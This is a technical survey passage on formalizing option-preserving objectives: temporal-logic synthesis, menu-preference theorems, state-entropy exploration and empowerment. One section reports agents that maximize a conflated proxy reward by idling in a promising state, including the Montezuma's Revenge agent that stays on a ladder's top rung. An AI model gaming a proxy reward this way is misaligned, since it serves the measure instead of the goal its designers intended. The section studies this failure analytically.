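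"Always able to return" is much easier than the general case. It belongs to a fragment of PCTL for which Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues showed that finite memory is enough and that the problem can be solved in exponential time. Brázdil, Forejt and Kučera extended the time bound to all PCTL formulas whose thresholds are 0 or 1 in *Controller Synthesis and Verification for Markov Decision Processes*. Their algorithm takes time exponential only in the length of the formula and polynomial in the size of the environment, which helps with a formula as short as this one.

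However, similar-looking requirements can need infinite memory. In one of their examples, in effect, two lights, a and b, start on. In each round the agent favors one light, which stays on, while the other goes off for a moment with probability 3/4. The agent must ensure that whenever a light is on, there is a positive probability that it will never go off again. An agent that always favors light a fails, because light b is then certain to go off again.

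The agent can meet the requirement by favoring one light at a time and keeping a counter. The counter starts at 1, goes up when a light goes off, and goes down when both stay on. When it reaches 0, the agent switches to favoring the other light and resets the counter to 1. Since the counter tends to rise, there is always a positive chance that the agent never switches again, in which case the favored light stays on forever. The other light also has a chance of staying on forever, because a streak of lucky rounds could keep it on until the agent switches to it. The counter can grow without limit, and no policy with finite memory meets the requirement.

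Designers may care more about whether an agent can return by a deadline than about whether it can return at all. Bordais and colleagues study requirements such as "at every step, the probability of reaching a good state within 5 steps is at least 0.95". If the good state is the hall, a door that opens on 99 tries out of 100 meets this requirement as long as the agent keeps trying it. A door that opens on 1 try out of 100 fails, because five tries give the agent only about a 5% chance of getting through. For deterministic policies with memory, Bordais and colleagues give a doubly exponential-time algorithm. If policies may randomize, the problem is undecidable for their full logic, which can also compare the probabilities of different events.

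Ohlmann and colleagues offer a more practical algorithm for another fragment, which allows nested requirements to avoid bad states with given probabilities. The algorithm is guaranteed to find a policy if some policy strictly exceeds all the probability thresholds. But the fragment has no operator for "eventually", so it can't express being able to return.

### Learning to satisfy a hyperproperty

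These algorithms assume a known transition function. *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) instead trains agents in environments with unknown transitions. It states the agents' requirements in HyperLTL, which puts phrases such as "for every run τ₁ there is a run τ₂" in front of an LTL formula about both runs. In the main example, a firefighter has to put out every fire on a grid and a medic has to rescue every victim. The two must stay close together, and the medic must not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has put out the fire.

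The method first replaces "there is a run τ₂" with a function that produces τ₂ from τ₁, so the medic's path responds to the firefighter's. It then converts the formula into a number, called robustness, that measures how far the runs are from violating or satisfying the formula. "Always" takes the lowest value over time, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of two values. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms train both policies with robustness as the reward.

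On a 3×3 grid, the trained agents needed about 144 steps to rescue the victims, while agents with a hand-designed reward needed 787. On a 5×5 grid, the trained agents needed about 8,058 steps, and the comparison agents failed to finish within 10,000. The method also led to more treasure per step in a diving game and more solutions to a domino-matching puzzle.

Its safety results are mixed. In a navigation task on four maps, Hsu and colleagues compared it with a "shield" that blocks unsafe actions. On the Pentagon map, their agents took about 12 steps, compared with 75 for agents with the shield, but averaged 0.53 collisions. Agents with the shield had none, and agents using the same learning algorithm with neither addition averaged 0.28. The collision figures are noisy, with a standard error of 0.5 for the new method on that map. The method also uses robustness as its reward, and maximizing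 robustness need not maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. Two policies that always satisfy a formula narrowly can have lower average robustness than two that usually satisfy it by a wide margin but sometimes fail.

None of the tasks requires an agent to stay able to return, and "there is a run" here means that a second policy has to learn to produce the run. One could adapt the idea by training a second agent to start wherever the first one is and go back to the hall. If it succeeds, return is possible from there, but if it fails, the door may be latched or the second agent may not have learned how to open it.

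## Does valuing options reduce to valuing what they will later yield?

Temporal logic can describe which options an agent has, but not why anyone would want them. Economists have approached that question through choices between menus, which are sets of alternatives to choose from later. In the house, the menu at each state is the set of states the agent can reach from it.

Suppose a diner must choose now which menu a restaurant will offer her next month. She is indifferent between {fish} and {meat}, but she prefers {fish, meat} to either. She can't be ranking menus by their best meal, because then fish and meat would be worth the same to her, and the best meal on {fish, meat} would be worth no more than the only meal on {fish}.

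Her ranking makes sense if she doesn't know what she will feel like eating. Suppose she is equally likely to want fish or meat, and the meal she wants is worth 1 and the other 0. Then {fish, meat} is worth 1, because she will get what she wants either way, while {fish} and {meat} are worth 0.5 each. On this account she cares only about meals, and she values options because she expects to use them.

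### Kreps's theorem

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, showed how far this explanation extends. Take a finite set of alternatives and a ranking of all the nonempty menus one can make from them. Kreps's conditions are that

- the ranking is complete and transitive,
- a menu is at least as good as any part of it (monotonicity), and
- if adding some items to a menu makes no difference, adding them to a longer version of that menu makes no difference either.

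A ranking meets these conditions if and only if some set S of "subjective states" and some utility function U represent it by

V(x) = Σ max U(b, s), with the maximum over the items b on menu x and the sum over all s in S.

Each subjective state is a taste the person might turn out to have. In each state, she picks the best item for that taste, and V adds up the utilities of these items across states. The theorem constructs S and U, which nobody observes directly, from the ranking.

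The third condition rules out some natural option-based objectives. Suppose an agent gets 1 if at least three states are reachable and 0 otherwise. Adding the closet to {hall} leaves the value at 0, since two states are still too few, but adding it to {hall, garden} raises the value to 1. Uncertainty about tastes can't explain this pattern, because someone who will choose only one state has no reason to want the closet only when the garden is also available.

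Kreps's theorem also preserves only the ranking of menus, not their numerical values. In a sum of maxima, a new item never adds more to a long menu than to a shorter menu contained in it. An agent that scores positions by the number of reachable states, N, ranks them the same way as one that scores them by N². But each added state raises N² by more than the last, so no sum of maxima can equal N², even after rescaling. Offered two reachable states for sure or an even chance of one or three, the first agent is indifferent, and the second takes the gamble. A Kreps formula can therefore match how the second agent ranks positions but not how it chooses between gambles on them. This matters for any agent that maximizes an expected sum over steps.

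### Which tastes does the diner expect to have?

Different sets of tastes can explain the same ranking of menus. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives an example with three alternatives, here fish, meat and pasta. The diner simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. Tastes 1 to 3 in the table explain her ranking, and so do tastes 4 to 6.

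| Meal | Taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 | Taste 4 | Taste 5 | Taste 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Meat | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pasta | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With tastes 1 to 3, menus of one, two and three meals are worth 4, 5 and 6. With tastes 4 to 6, they are worth 3, 5 and 6. Both sets of tastes rank the menus the same way, but they have no taste in common, since only tastes 1 to 3 involve a tie between two meals.

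Dekel and colleagues remove much of this ambiguity by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose the menu has fish and a coin flip between meat and pasta, and the restaurant offers to add a coin flip between fish and meat. With tastes 1 to 3, the menu is worth 5 with or without the new item, because it is never better than everything already there. With tastes 4 to 6, the menu's value rises from 4.5 to 5, because a diner with taste 5 would choose the new coin flip. So if the diner will pay for this addition, tastes 1 to 3 can't be right.

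They prove that the set of tastes is essentially unique if each taste satisfies the expected-utility axioms. Apart from some standard technical conditions, their most general version requires only that the diner be indifferent to randomization, meaning she does not care whether lotteries over a menu's existing items are added to it. A 2007 corrigendum by Dekel, Lipman and colleagues strengthens the axioms for their two more specific versions.

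We can know the diner's possible tastes without knowing how likely the diner thinks each one is. A taste with probability 1/2 that makes fish worth 1 adds 0.5 to a menu with fish on it, and so does a taste with probability 2/3 that makes fish worth 0.75. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that the standard formulas therefore can't separate tastes from beliefs. His solution is to let the ranking of menus depend on observable facts. For example, we could ask the diner to rank menus for a hot day and for a cold one.

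### When more options are worse

People sometimes prefer a shorter menu because it leaves out a tempting option. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) models this preference by valuing a menu at the maximum of u + v over its items, minus the maximum of v, where u measures how good the diner now judges an item to be and v measures how tempting it is. Suppose fruit has u = 2 and v = 0, and cake has u = 0 and v = 1. Then {fruit} is worth 2, {cake} is worth 0, and {fruit, cake} is worth 1. Given both, the diner takes the fruit, but resisting the cake lowers the menu's value by 1.

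This is still a sum of maxima, but one has a minus sign. Dekel and colleagues drop monotonicity, which allows any number of tastes with minus signs. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that the union of two menus always ranks between them. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that this assumption rules out plausible kinds of temptation. For example, a diner who doesn't know whether she will crave something sweet or something salty may rank {fruit, cake, crisps} below both {fruit, cake} and {fruit, crisps}.

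The objective "never have an unsafe state within reach" has the same form. It is minus the maximum, over the reachable states, of a utility that is 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others. A designer might want this because the agent could later choose an unsafe state or end up in one by accident. If neither could happen, it is less clear why having an unsafe state within reach should count against the agent.

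Allowing minus signs lets the formula represent many more preferences. *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings* (Gorno, 2016) obtains an additive formula for finite sets while relaxing both monotonicity and Kreps's third condition. For example, the objective "at least three states within reach" has no Kreps formula, but it has one with minus signs. In the house, this formula adds 1 for each reachable room, subtracts 1 for each pair of rooms that includes a reachable one, and adds 1 if any room is reachable. The total is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 with one reachable room, 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 with two, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 with three. Apart from its sign, each term is the value of the best reachable room under some taste, such as one that values the hall and the garden at 1 and any other room at 0.

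We can reproduce any assignment of numbers to the menus of a finite set in this way. So if we allow minus signs, we can't infer why someone holds an objective from the fact that it has such a formula.

### Freedom of choice as an end

Some people think having a choice is good even for someone who already knows what she will choose. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) traces the contrast between the instrumental and the intrinsic value of freedom to the economist Amartya Sen and others. Sen's best-known example compares fasting with starving. Two people may eat equally little, but only the one fasting could have eaten. In the house, staying in the closet when the door opens differs in the same way from staying there when it latches. Sen suggested including the rejected alternatives in the description of an act, which amounts to using an extended outcome.

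Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to compare how much freedom different menus offer. They proposed three axioms:

- All menus with only one item offer equal freedom. (Van Hees, in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, gives this axiom's name as "Indifference Between No-choice Situations".)
- A menu with two items offers more freedom than a menu with just one of them.
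- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which offers more freedom.

Together with transitivity, these axioms imply that we must rank menus by their number of items. By the first axiom, {fish} and {meat} offer equal freedom. By the third, they stay equal when we add the same other items to both, one at a time, so replacing fish with meat never changes how much freedom a menu offers. The same is true of any other swap, and a series of swaps can turn any menu into any other of the same length, so all menus of the same length offer equal freedom. The menu {fish, meat} offers more freedom than {fish}, and adding the same other items to both shows that a menu of n + 1 items always offers more than a menu of n.

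The third axiom seems the weakest. {Train} and {blue car} offer equal freedom, so the axiom implies that {train, red car} and {blue car, red car} also offer equal freedom, although the two cars differ only in color. Counting reachable states has the same defect. If a designer divides the garden into 50 squares, an agent that counts states will care a great deal about the garden and hardly at all about the closet, though nothing in the house has changed. Klemisch-Ahlert proposes also considering the range a menu covers, so that two similar items count for less than two very different ones.

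### Counting as a forecast

Pattanaik and Xu's axioms concern freedom rather than later satisfaction, but ranking menus by their number of items also fits Kreps's formula. The formula uses one subjective state for each alternative, in which that alternative is worth 1 and all others are worth 0. In each state, the best item on the menu is worth 1 if the menu includes that state's alternative and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum over states, V(x), is the number of items on menu x. The ranking therefore fits both someone who values freedom for itself and someone who expects to want exactly one thing but has no idea which.

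We can make the second account true in the house example. Suppose that at some point the agent receives a call that names the hall, the closet or the garden, each with probability 1/3. The agent gets 1 if it goes to that room, or stays there if it is already there. An agent in the latched closet can obey only if the call names the closet, so its chance of obeying is 1/3. Anywhere else in either house, it can always obey. The agent's best chance of obeying is therefore N/3, where N is the number of states it can reach just before the call.

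If the trajectory records the call, one ordinary utility over trajectories now works in both houses. It assigns 1 to runs in which the agent goes where it is called, and 0 to the rest. The earlier counterexample relied on an agent that never tries the closet door, but here an agent that waits in the closet and obeys the call will try the door whenever it is called to another room.

But this utility preserves N's ranking among policies that respond to the call as well as they can, not among all policies. An agent that keeps every room within reach and then ignores the call succeeds only if the call names the room it is already in. It scores 1/3, the same as an agent locked in the closet, whereas a count of reachable states would give it the maximum score. Kreps's formula takes the *best* item on the menu for each taste, so it assumes that the agent will choose well.

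And in the original house, nobody calls. We can still score a state by how well the agent *would* do if someone called, but that takes us back to extended outcomes. (Attainable utility, a measure from work on side effects, similarly scores a state by how well an agent could do at tasks that nobody has given it.)

### What does the formula explain?

A defender of the instrumental view can appeal to how economists treat probability. The statistician Leonard Savage showed that people whose choices satisfy certain axioms act as if they had probabilities in mind, and economists don't usually ask whether those people really think in probabilities. Likewise, if someone ranks menus as if she were unsure of her future tastes, perhaps we don't need "intrinsic value" to explain her ranking. Dekel and colleagues draw the comparison with Savage but take no position on whether the agent actually foresees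 the possibilities in the formula.

A defender of intrinsic value can reply that the formula may not describe what the person believes. A diner who is sure she will never want pasta may still want to be the one who turns it down. The theorem still assigns her a "pasta taste" because her ranking satisfies the axioms. It would do so whatever her reason for liking longer menus, so the "pasta taste" isn't evidence that she expects to want pasta.

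I think the second side is right about this, but the two explanations make different predictions outside the original choice of menus. Suppose the diner learns for certain that she will want fish. If she valued having meat on the menu only because she might want it, she should now be indifferent between {fish, meat} and {fish}. If she still prefers the longer menu, one could say she isn't quite certain after all, but that becomes less plausible the more she would give up to keep meat on the menu.

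People's later choices are also evidence. In *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, Ahn and Sarver combine choices between menus with choices from them, and show when the tastes inferred from the two match. If they match, the person has correctly anticipated her own choices, and the combined data also determine how likely she thought each taste was. Suppose a diner pays extra for {fish, meat} every week for years and always orders fish. A correct forecast of her own choices can explain at most a small payment, unless meat would have been extremely valuable to her on some rare occasion.

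A third test adds a coin flip between fish and meat to the menu {fish, meat}. Someone who counts every available act as an option would consider the new menu better because it has three items. A diner whose tastes satisfy the expected-utility axioms gains nothing from the coin flip, because it is never better than both fish and meat. The uniqueness result of Dekel and colleagues therefore excludes this literal counting from the start.

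### Writing a means down as an end

Whether someone values options as a means or as an end may not matter in a single choice between menus, but it matters a great deal when a designer rewards an agent at every step for having options. Suppose a diner gets a reward of 1 for eating what she wants, and also 1 for every minute she spends with the menu open. If ordering closes the menu for good, she does best by never ordering.

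*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies this mistake, which it calls conflating reward and value. A state's reward is what it yields in itself, while its value also includes what it leads to. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difference with chess. A player protects her queen only because it helps her win, so an accurate reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position.

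The model has three states. In the "common" state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave reaches an intermediate state with a small probability ε per step. The reward there is −1, and the agent can stay or move to the goal, where the reward is M. After one step at the goal, it returns to the common state. A policy's score is its average reward per step.

A proxy reward conflates reward and value to degree β if, up to scaling and shifting, it is (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value under the best policy. Take ε = 0.01, M = 20 and β = 0.1:

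| State | True reward | Value, compared with the common state | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 20.0 |

Always moving on is the best policy, with a true average reward of about 0.19 per step, because the agent reaches the goal only once in about 102 steps. Under the proxy reward, the same policy averages 0.21, but an agent that stays in the intermediate state gets 0.96 at every step. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there forever, one step from the goal, and earns a true average of −1, the lowest possible. With these numbers, a β of about 0.06 is enough to make staying optimal under the proxy.

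For any fixed degree of conflation above zero, maximizing the proxy gives the worst possible policy once M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof covers only this three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some states with high value but low reward are easy to occupy. States that keep options open are often easy to occupy. In the house, for example, an agent can stand in the hall forever with all three rooms within reach.

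They also show how a designer could make this mistake unintentionally. A common way to learn a reward is to show people two short clips of behavior and ask which is better. The standard method assumes that people compare the clips' total rewards, but people may also prefer the clip that ends in a more promising position. Suppose each clip is a single move, both clips start in the same state, and people judge by the value of where the move leads. With unlimited comparisons linking all the states, the method then learns the value function plus a constant, which is conflation to degree 1. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, this conflation produces the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.01.

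A practical example comes from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key it needs to complete the level. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent with a reward learned from human feedback, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent received reward for being in a promising position and could stay there indefinitely, while completing the level would have ended the game. This explanation fits the agent's behavior, but the case doesn't test the theorem. Marklund and colleagues say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value.

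If options are only a means, the designer can reward *changes* in their value instead of the value itself. This is potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. The agent in the three-state model would then gain something by entering the intermediate state but nothing more by staying there. But someone who cares about freedom itself needs a reward for the options themselves, which shaping doesn't provide. Rewarding only good meals would be the opposite error in her case, because once the agent is sure that she will order fish, it has no reason to keep meat on the menu.

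## Is spreading visits over many states an expected utility?

A designer who wants an agent to explore a house may care more about how many rooms it enters than about how many it could enter. Designers often state this goal as spreading the agent's visits as evenly as possible over the states. Like an option-based objective, this favors variety, but it scores the states that a policy actually reaches, pooled over all the runs the policy might produce.

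The usual measure of spread is entropy. If a policy spends a share d(s) of its time in state s, the entropy of its visits is

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log₂ d(s)

in bits. This is 0 if the agent is always in one state, and log₂ n if it divides its time equally among n states. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) made it the objective for agents that explore without any other reward.

### One choice between two rooms

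Suppose an agent stands in a doorway, chooses room A or room B, and stays there forever. If it always chooses A or always chooses B, the long-run entropy of its visits is 0. If it tosses a fair coin, it spends half its time in each room, averaged across runs, so the entropy is 1 bit.

No utility over trajectories ranks the coin above both sure choices. The only possible trajectories are ξ_A and ξ_B, so the coin's expected utility is ½U(ξ_A) + ½U(ξ_B), which can't exceed the larger of U(ξ_A) and U(ξ_B). The preference for the coin violates independence, one of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The designer is indifferent between A for sure and B for sure, so by independence she should remain indifferent if we mix each half and half with B. But the first mixture is the coin, which she prefers, and the second is B for sure.

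Counting reachable states doesn't distinguish these policies, because under each one the agent starts with both rooms within reach and ends with one. The two objectives also fail to be trajectory utilities for different reasons. The house objective can be expressed as an ordinary reward in each house, but no single utility works in both. The entropy of visits can't be expressed as an expected utility even in one environment, and adding the transition function to the outcome doesn't help, because all three policies face the same transition function.

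### The shape of the problem

The problem is easier to see with occupancy measures. Multiplying a policy's discounted visit counts by 1 − γ gives a probability distribution. With γ = 0.9, an agent that enters the closet and stays there has 0.1 of its visits in the hall and 0.9 in the closet, for an entropy of about 0.47 bits. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the closet and the garden has shares of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, for an entropy of about 1.37 bits. The maximum for three rooms is about 1.58 bits.

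*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that occupancy measures and stationary policies correspond one to one on the states the agent can reach from the start. To recover the policy from an occupancy measure, we divide how often the agent takes an action in a state by how often it is in that state.

*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces. The expected return of a Markov reward is a linear function on this shape, so some corner always maximizes it, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. Entropy is curved and can reach its maximum inside the shape. In the two-room example, the shape is a line from "always A" to "always B". Expected return changes at a constant rate along this line or stays level, while entropy rises from 0 at each end to 1 bit halfway.

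Researchers now study such objectives under the name "reinforcement learning with general utility". *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this using an arbitrary function of the occupancy measure. Another such objective is to imitate an expert by matching how often the expert visits each state.

Entropy has a single peak as a function of the visits, but not necessarily as a function of the policy's action probabilities. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* gives an example in which two policies each spread their visits evenly over three states, but a policy that averages their action probabilities in every state does not. Tossing a coin once to decide which of the two policies to follow averages their visits.

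### Comparing 17 ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues' comparison shows where objectives like this belong. For each of the 289 ordered pairs of formalisms, Subramani and colleagues ask whether the first can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the second can, in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Three of the formalisms form a ladder:

| What receives a number | An objective it can express | An objective it can't express |
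|---|---|---|
| Each trajectory, with the numbers then averaged | Maximize the chance of visiting the garden | Choose between two rooms with a fair coin |
| Each probability distribution over trajectories | Choose between two rooms with a fair coin | Be disposed to leave a closet the agent never enters |
| Each policy | Be disposed to leave a closet the agent never enters | Maximize the chance of one goal, and use the chance of another only to break ties |

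Their Theorem 3.3 shows that assigning numbers to occupancy measures is exactly as expressive as assigning them to distributions over trajectories. If two stationary policies make every transition equally often, they also produce every trajectory with the same probability. A third formalism, which allows any function of a list of expected returns, is just as expressive. If each transition has its own reward function, equal to 1 for that transition and 0 for all others, the expected returns are the occupancy measure. In a house with three rooms and four actions, this takes 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 reward functions.

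Proposition 3.8 is the earlier result that no trajectory utility can express a threshold on a trajectory's probability. Subramani and colleagues create the threshold by applying a step function to the expected return. If they applied it to each trajectory's return before averaging, the objective would be the expected value of an ordinary trajectory utility.

The limit in the second row of the table comes from Proposition 3.9, the earlier result about policies that differ only in states they never visit. Such policies have the same occupancy measure, so the entropy of visits can't distinguish them either.

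Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 3.3 depends on stationary policies. Suppose an agent in the garden can sit or stand at each step. One policy tosses a coin at every step, while another tosses a coin once and repeats the result forever. Both sit half the time on average, so their occupancy measures are the same. But only the second is certain to never change posture, and a utility over trajectories can reward that. So when policies can have memory, a trajectory utility can express things that an occupancy measure leaves out. The results about what a formalism can't express still hold for policies with memory.

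They also admit that some of their equivalences need unlimited numerical precision or a very large number of rewards. They say they haven't assessed which formalisms are practical to optimize, but they suspect that the most expressive ones are not. They also question the value of extra expressiveness. In an environment with finitely many possible trajectories, any ranking of trajectory distributions that no trajectory utility can express violates the continuity axiom or the independence axiom. If we accept both axioms, we may have little reason to want such a ranking.

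### One run or many

Exploration is a good reason to prefer the coin. A designer who collects data from 1,000 runs wants to see both rooms, and the coin makes that almost certain. She values the batch of runs as a whole rather than any single run.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, define an objective of this kind. They run a policy n times, pool the visits, measure the entropy of the pooled visits, and take the expected value. For an agent that tosses a new coin in each run of the two-room example, this gives:

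| Number of runs | Expected entropy of pooled visits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.5 bits |
| 10 | About 0.92 bits |
| 100 | About 0.99 bits |

This is an expected utility if we take the outcome to be the whole batch of runs instead of a single trajectory. It satisfies independence, and it approaches the original objective as n grows. An agent that tosses one coin to decide every run gets 0 bits, the same as an agent that always chooses A. An agent that tosses a new coin for each run does better because its batches can include both rooms.

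With n = 1, the outcome is a single trajectory, and the objective is an ordinary utility over trajectories. But it isn't a Markov reward. Suppose an agent can move freely between rooms A and B, starts in A, and has four steps. The runs AAAB and ABBB have the same entropy, so a reward for being in a room must be the same for both rooms. AAAA then scores as much as AABB, although AAAA has an entropy of 0 bits and AABB has an entropy of 1 bit.

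Mutti and colleagues recover a Markov reward by making the whole history the state. The reward is 0 until the last step and then equals the entropy of the visits in that run. This works for any function of the visits, but the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the run. With three rooms, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of 10 visits and about 3.5 billion sequences of 20.

An agent needs memory to do well at this task. In the house where the closet door opens, an agent back in the hall should go to whichever room it has neglected, but it can't tell which one that is from its current state. In *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) prove that deterministic policies with memory are enough, that policies without memory generally do worse, and that finding the best policy is NP-hard.

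In a test with three states and runs of six steps, the best policy for a single run always divided its time evenly among the states. The best policy for the average over infinitely many runs randomized in every state, so some of its runs were uneven. The difference could matter for a robot that trains in a simulator and then gets only one run in the real world.

Longer runs sometimes remove the difference. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the two versions agree for long-run averages if every policy ends up circulating through a single set of states. If an agent can end up in one of several sets that it never leaves, the two versions generally differ. In the two-room example, the coin gives 1 bit across runs and 0 bits within a run, however long the run is. With discounting, the two versions generally differ even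 if there is only one such set.

### Rewards that change during training

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can still find a policy that maximizes the entropy of visits across runs. The method is a game between a "policy player", which maximizes the current reward, and a "cost player", which keeps changing that reward. For entropy, the cost player can lower a state's reward as its share of past visits grows. If the policy player has mostly gone to A, the reward for B is higher, so the policy player goes to B next. Averaged over rounds, its visits approach an even split, and with suitable learning algorithms the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds.

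The solution is this average, not the final policy or reward. When visits are split evenly, both rooms have the same reward, so an agent maximizing that reward has no reason to prefer flipping the coin to always choosing A. Zahavy and colleagues prove that in some environments no fixed reward has the same optimal policies as entropy, because every reward has a deterministic optimal policy and entropy may not. Reward is therefore "enough" as a training signal, but entropy is still the objective that determines how the reward should change.

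*Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) uses a similar game, in which one player forecasts which states the agent will visit and the agent earns reward for visits the forecaster failed to predict.

One can also write the entropy as an expected reward by letting the reward depend on the policy. If each visit to a state s earns a reward of −log₂ d(s), where d(s) is the policy's share of visits to s, the average reward is H(d) by definition. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) uses this reward for pairs of states and actions. It averages over the long run because discounting would spread the discounted visits instead of the visits themselves. *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (2023) combines a bonus for rare states with one for rare actions and calls this a "policy-dependent reward". According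 to *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), some recent methods estimate a policy's visits from samples and use them to calculate "pseudo-rewards".

With a policy-dependent reward, a run that stays in A is worth 0 per step if the agent was certain to choose A and 1 if it tossed a coin. In the house example, one trajectory also had two values, but the difference came from the door, so we could add the transition function to the outcome. Here we would have to add the policy, which is a much larger concession because *any* score J(π) becomes an expected utility if we define U(π, ξ) = J(π). We learn very little about this ranking of policies by representing it that way, since the same can be done for every ranking that has a numerical score.

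### Entropy of future paths

Some proposals measure the variety of possible futures instead of the variety of states. Causal entropic forces, which Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed in 2013, push a system toward states that leave a greater variety of paths open. Because the system's dynamics determine how likely each path is, this variety depends only on the current state and the dynamics for a given horizon. If an agent received it as a reward, it would therefore be a modal reward. In any single known environment, an ordinary reward could replace it.

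Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues' maximum occupancy principle also depends on the agent's own choices. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), they argue that the goal of behavior is to occupy as many paths of actions and states as possible, and that food and other rewards are means to keep moving. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the objective as a discounted sum of two entropies, with weights α and β. In effect, each step earns

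−α log₂ π(a | s) − β log₂ τ(s′ | s, a)

so unlikely actions and unlikely transitions both count in the agent's favor. The second term depends on the transition function, and its expected value for each state and action is a modal reward. The first depends on the policy, which makes the coin better than either sure choice in the two-room example. The principle is therefore not a utility over trajectories even in one environment.

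The amount of path entropy an agent can achieve does depend on its options. In the house, nothing is random, so only the first term matters. Set α to 1 and γ to 0.9, and let the agent in the closet either stand still or try the door. The most path entropy it can achieve from a state s is

V(s) = log₂ Σ 2^(γV(s′))

with one term in the sum for each action, where s′ is the state it leads to. The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to its term.

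| Starting room | Latching door | Opening door |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 11.5 bits | 13.0 bits |
| Garden | 11.3 bits | 12.5 bits |
| Closet | 10.0 bits | 12.5 bits |

The latch makes the closet only slightly worse, because a locked-in agent can still choose at random between standing still and pushing a door that never opens, which gives it 1 bit per step. From the hall, the best policy enters the latching closet about 17% of the time, so the agent is certain to get locked in eventually.

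Moreno-Bote and colleagues report that their agents avoid terminal states, where no more path entropy is available, and behave almost as if they had goals when survival requires it. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), which extends the principle to agents with uncertain beliefs, describes the same tendency. The calculation for the house also shows this avoidance if we remove the agent's choices in the closet. With only one action available there, the chance of entering falls to about 1 in 1,000 each time the agent chooses in the hall. The agent avoids the closet because entering would end its choices between actions, whether or not those actions lead anywhere.

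## Can empowerment be written as a reward over states and models?

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent can influence what it later observes. An agent locked in the closet can still choose between standing still and pushing the door. Path entropy counts that choice as 1 bit per step, but the agent's empowerment is zero because both actions have the same result. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) motivates the measure by noting that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Empowerment is meant to measure this kind of preparedness.

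### How to calculate it

We can treat the agent's action A as a message and its later observation S′ as what a receiver gets. The mutual information between them,

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A),

is the number of bits that the observation reveals about the action, on average. It depends on how often the agent chooses each action. Empowerment is the largest value that any probabilities p(a) can give:

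Emp(s, τ) = max I(A; S′), with the maximum over p(a), starting from state s.

Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity. For n steps, A is a sequence of n actions that the agent fixes in advance, and S′ is what it observes at the end.

If nothing is random, the action determines the observation, so H(S′ | A) is 0. The maximum is then the largest possible entropy of S′, which the agent gets by making all reachable results equally likely. So in a deterministic world where the agent observes the state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states it can reach in n steps. In the house, this gives:

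| Room | One step, latching door | One step, opening door | Two steps, latching door | Two steps, opening door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Garden | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Closet | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |

With two steps, empowerment ranks the rooms the same way as counting reachable states does. But the logarithm changes how the agent values gambles. An even chance of having one or four rooms within reach averages 1 bit, the same as having two for sure. Counting would favor the gamble, which averages 2.5 rooms.

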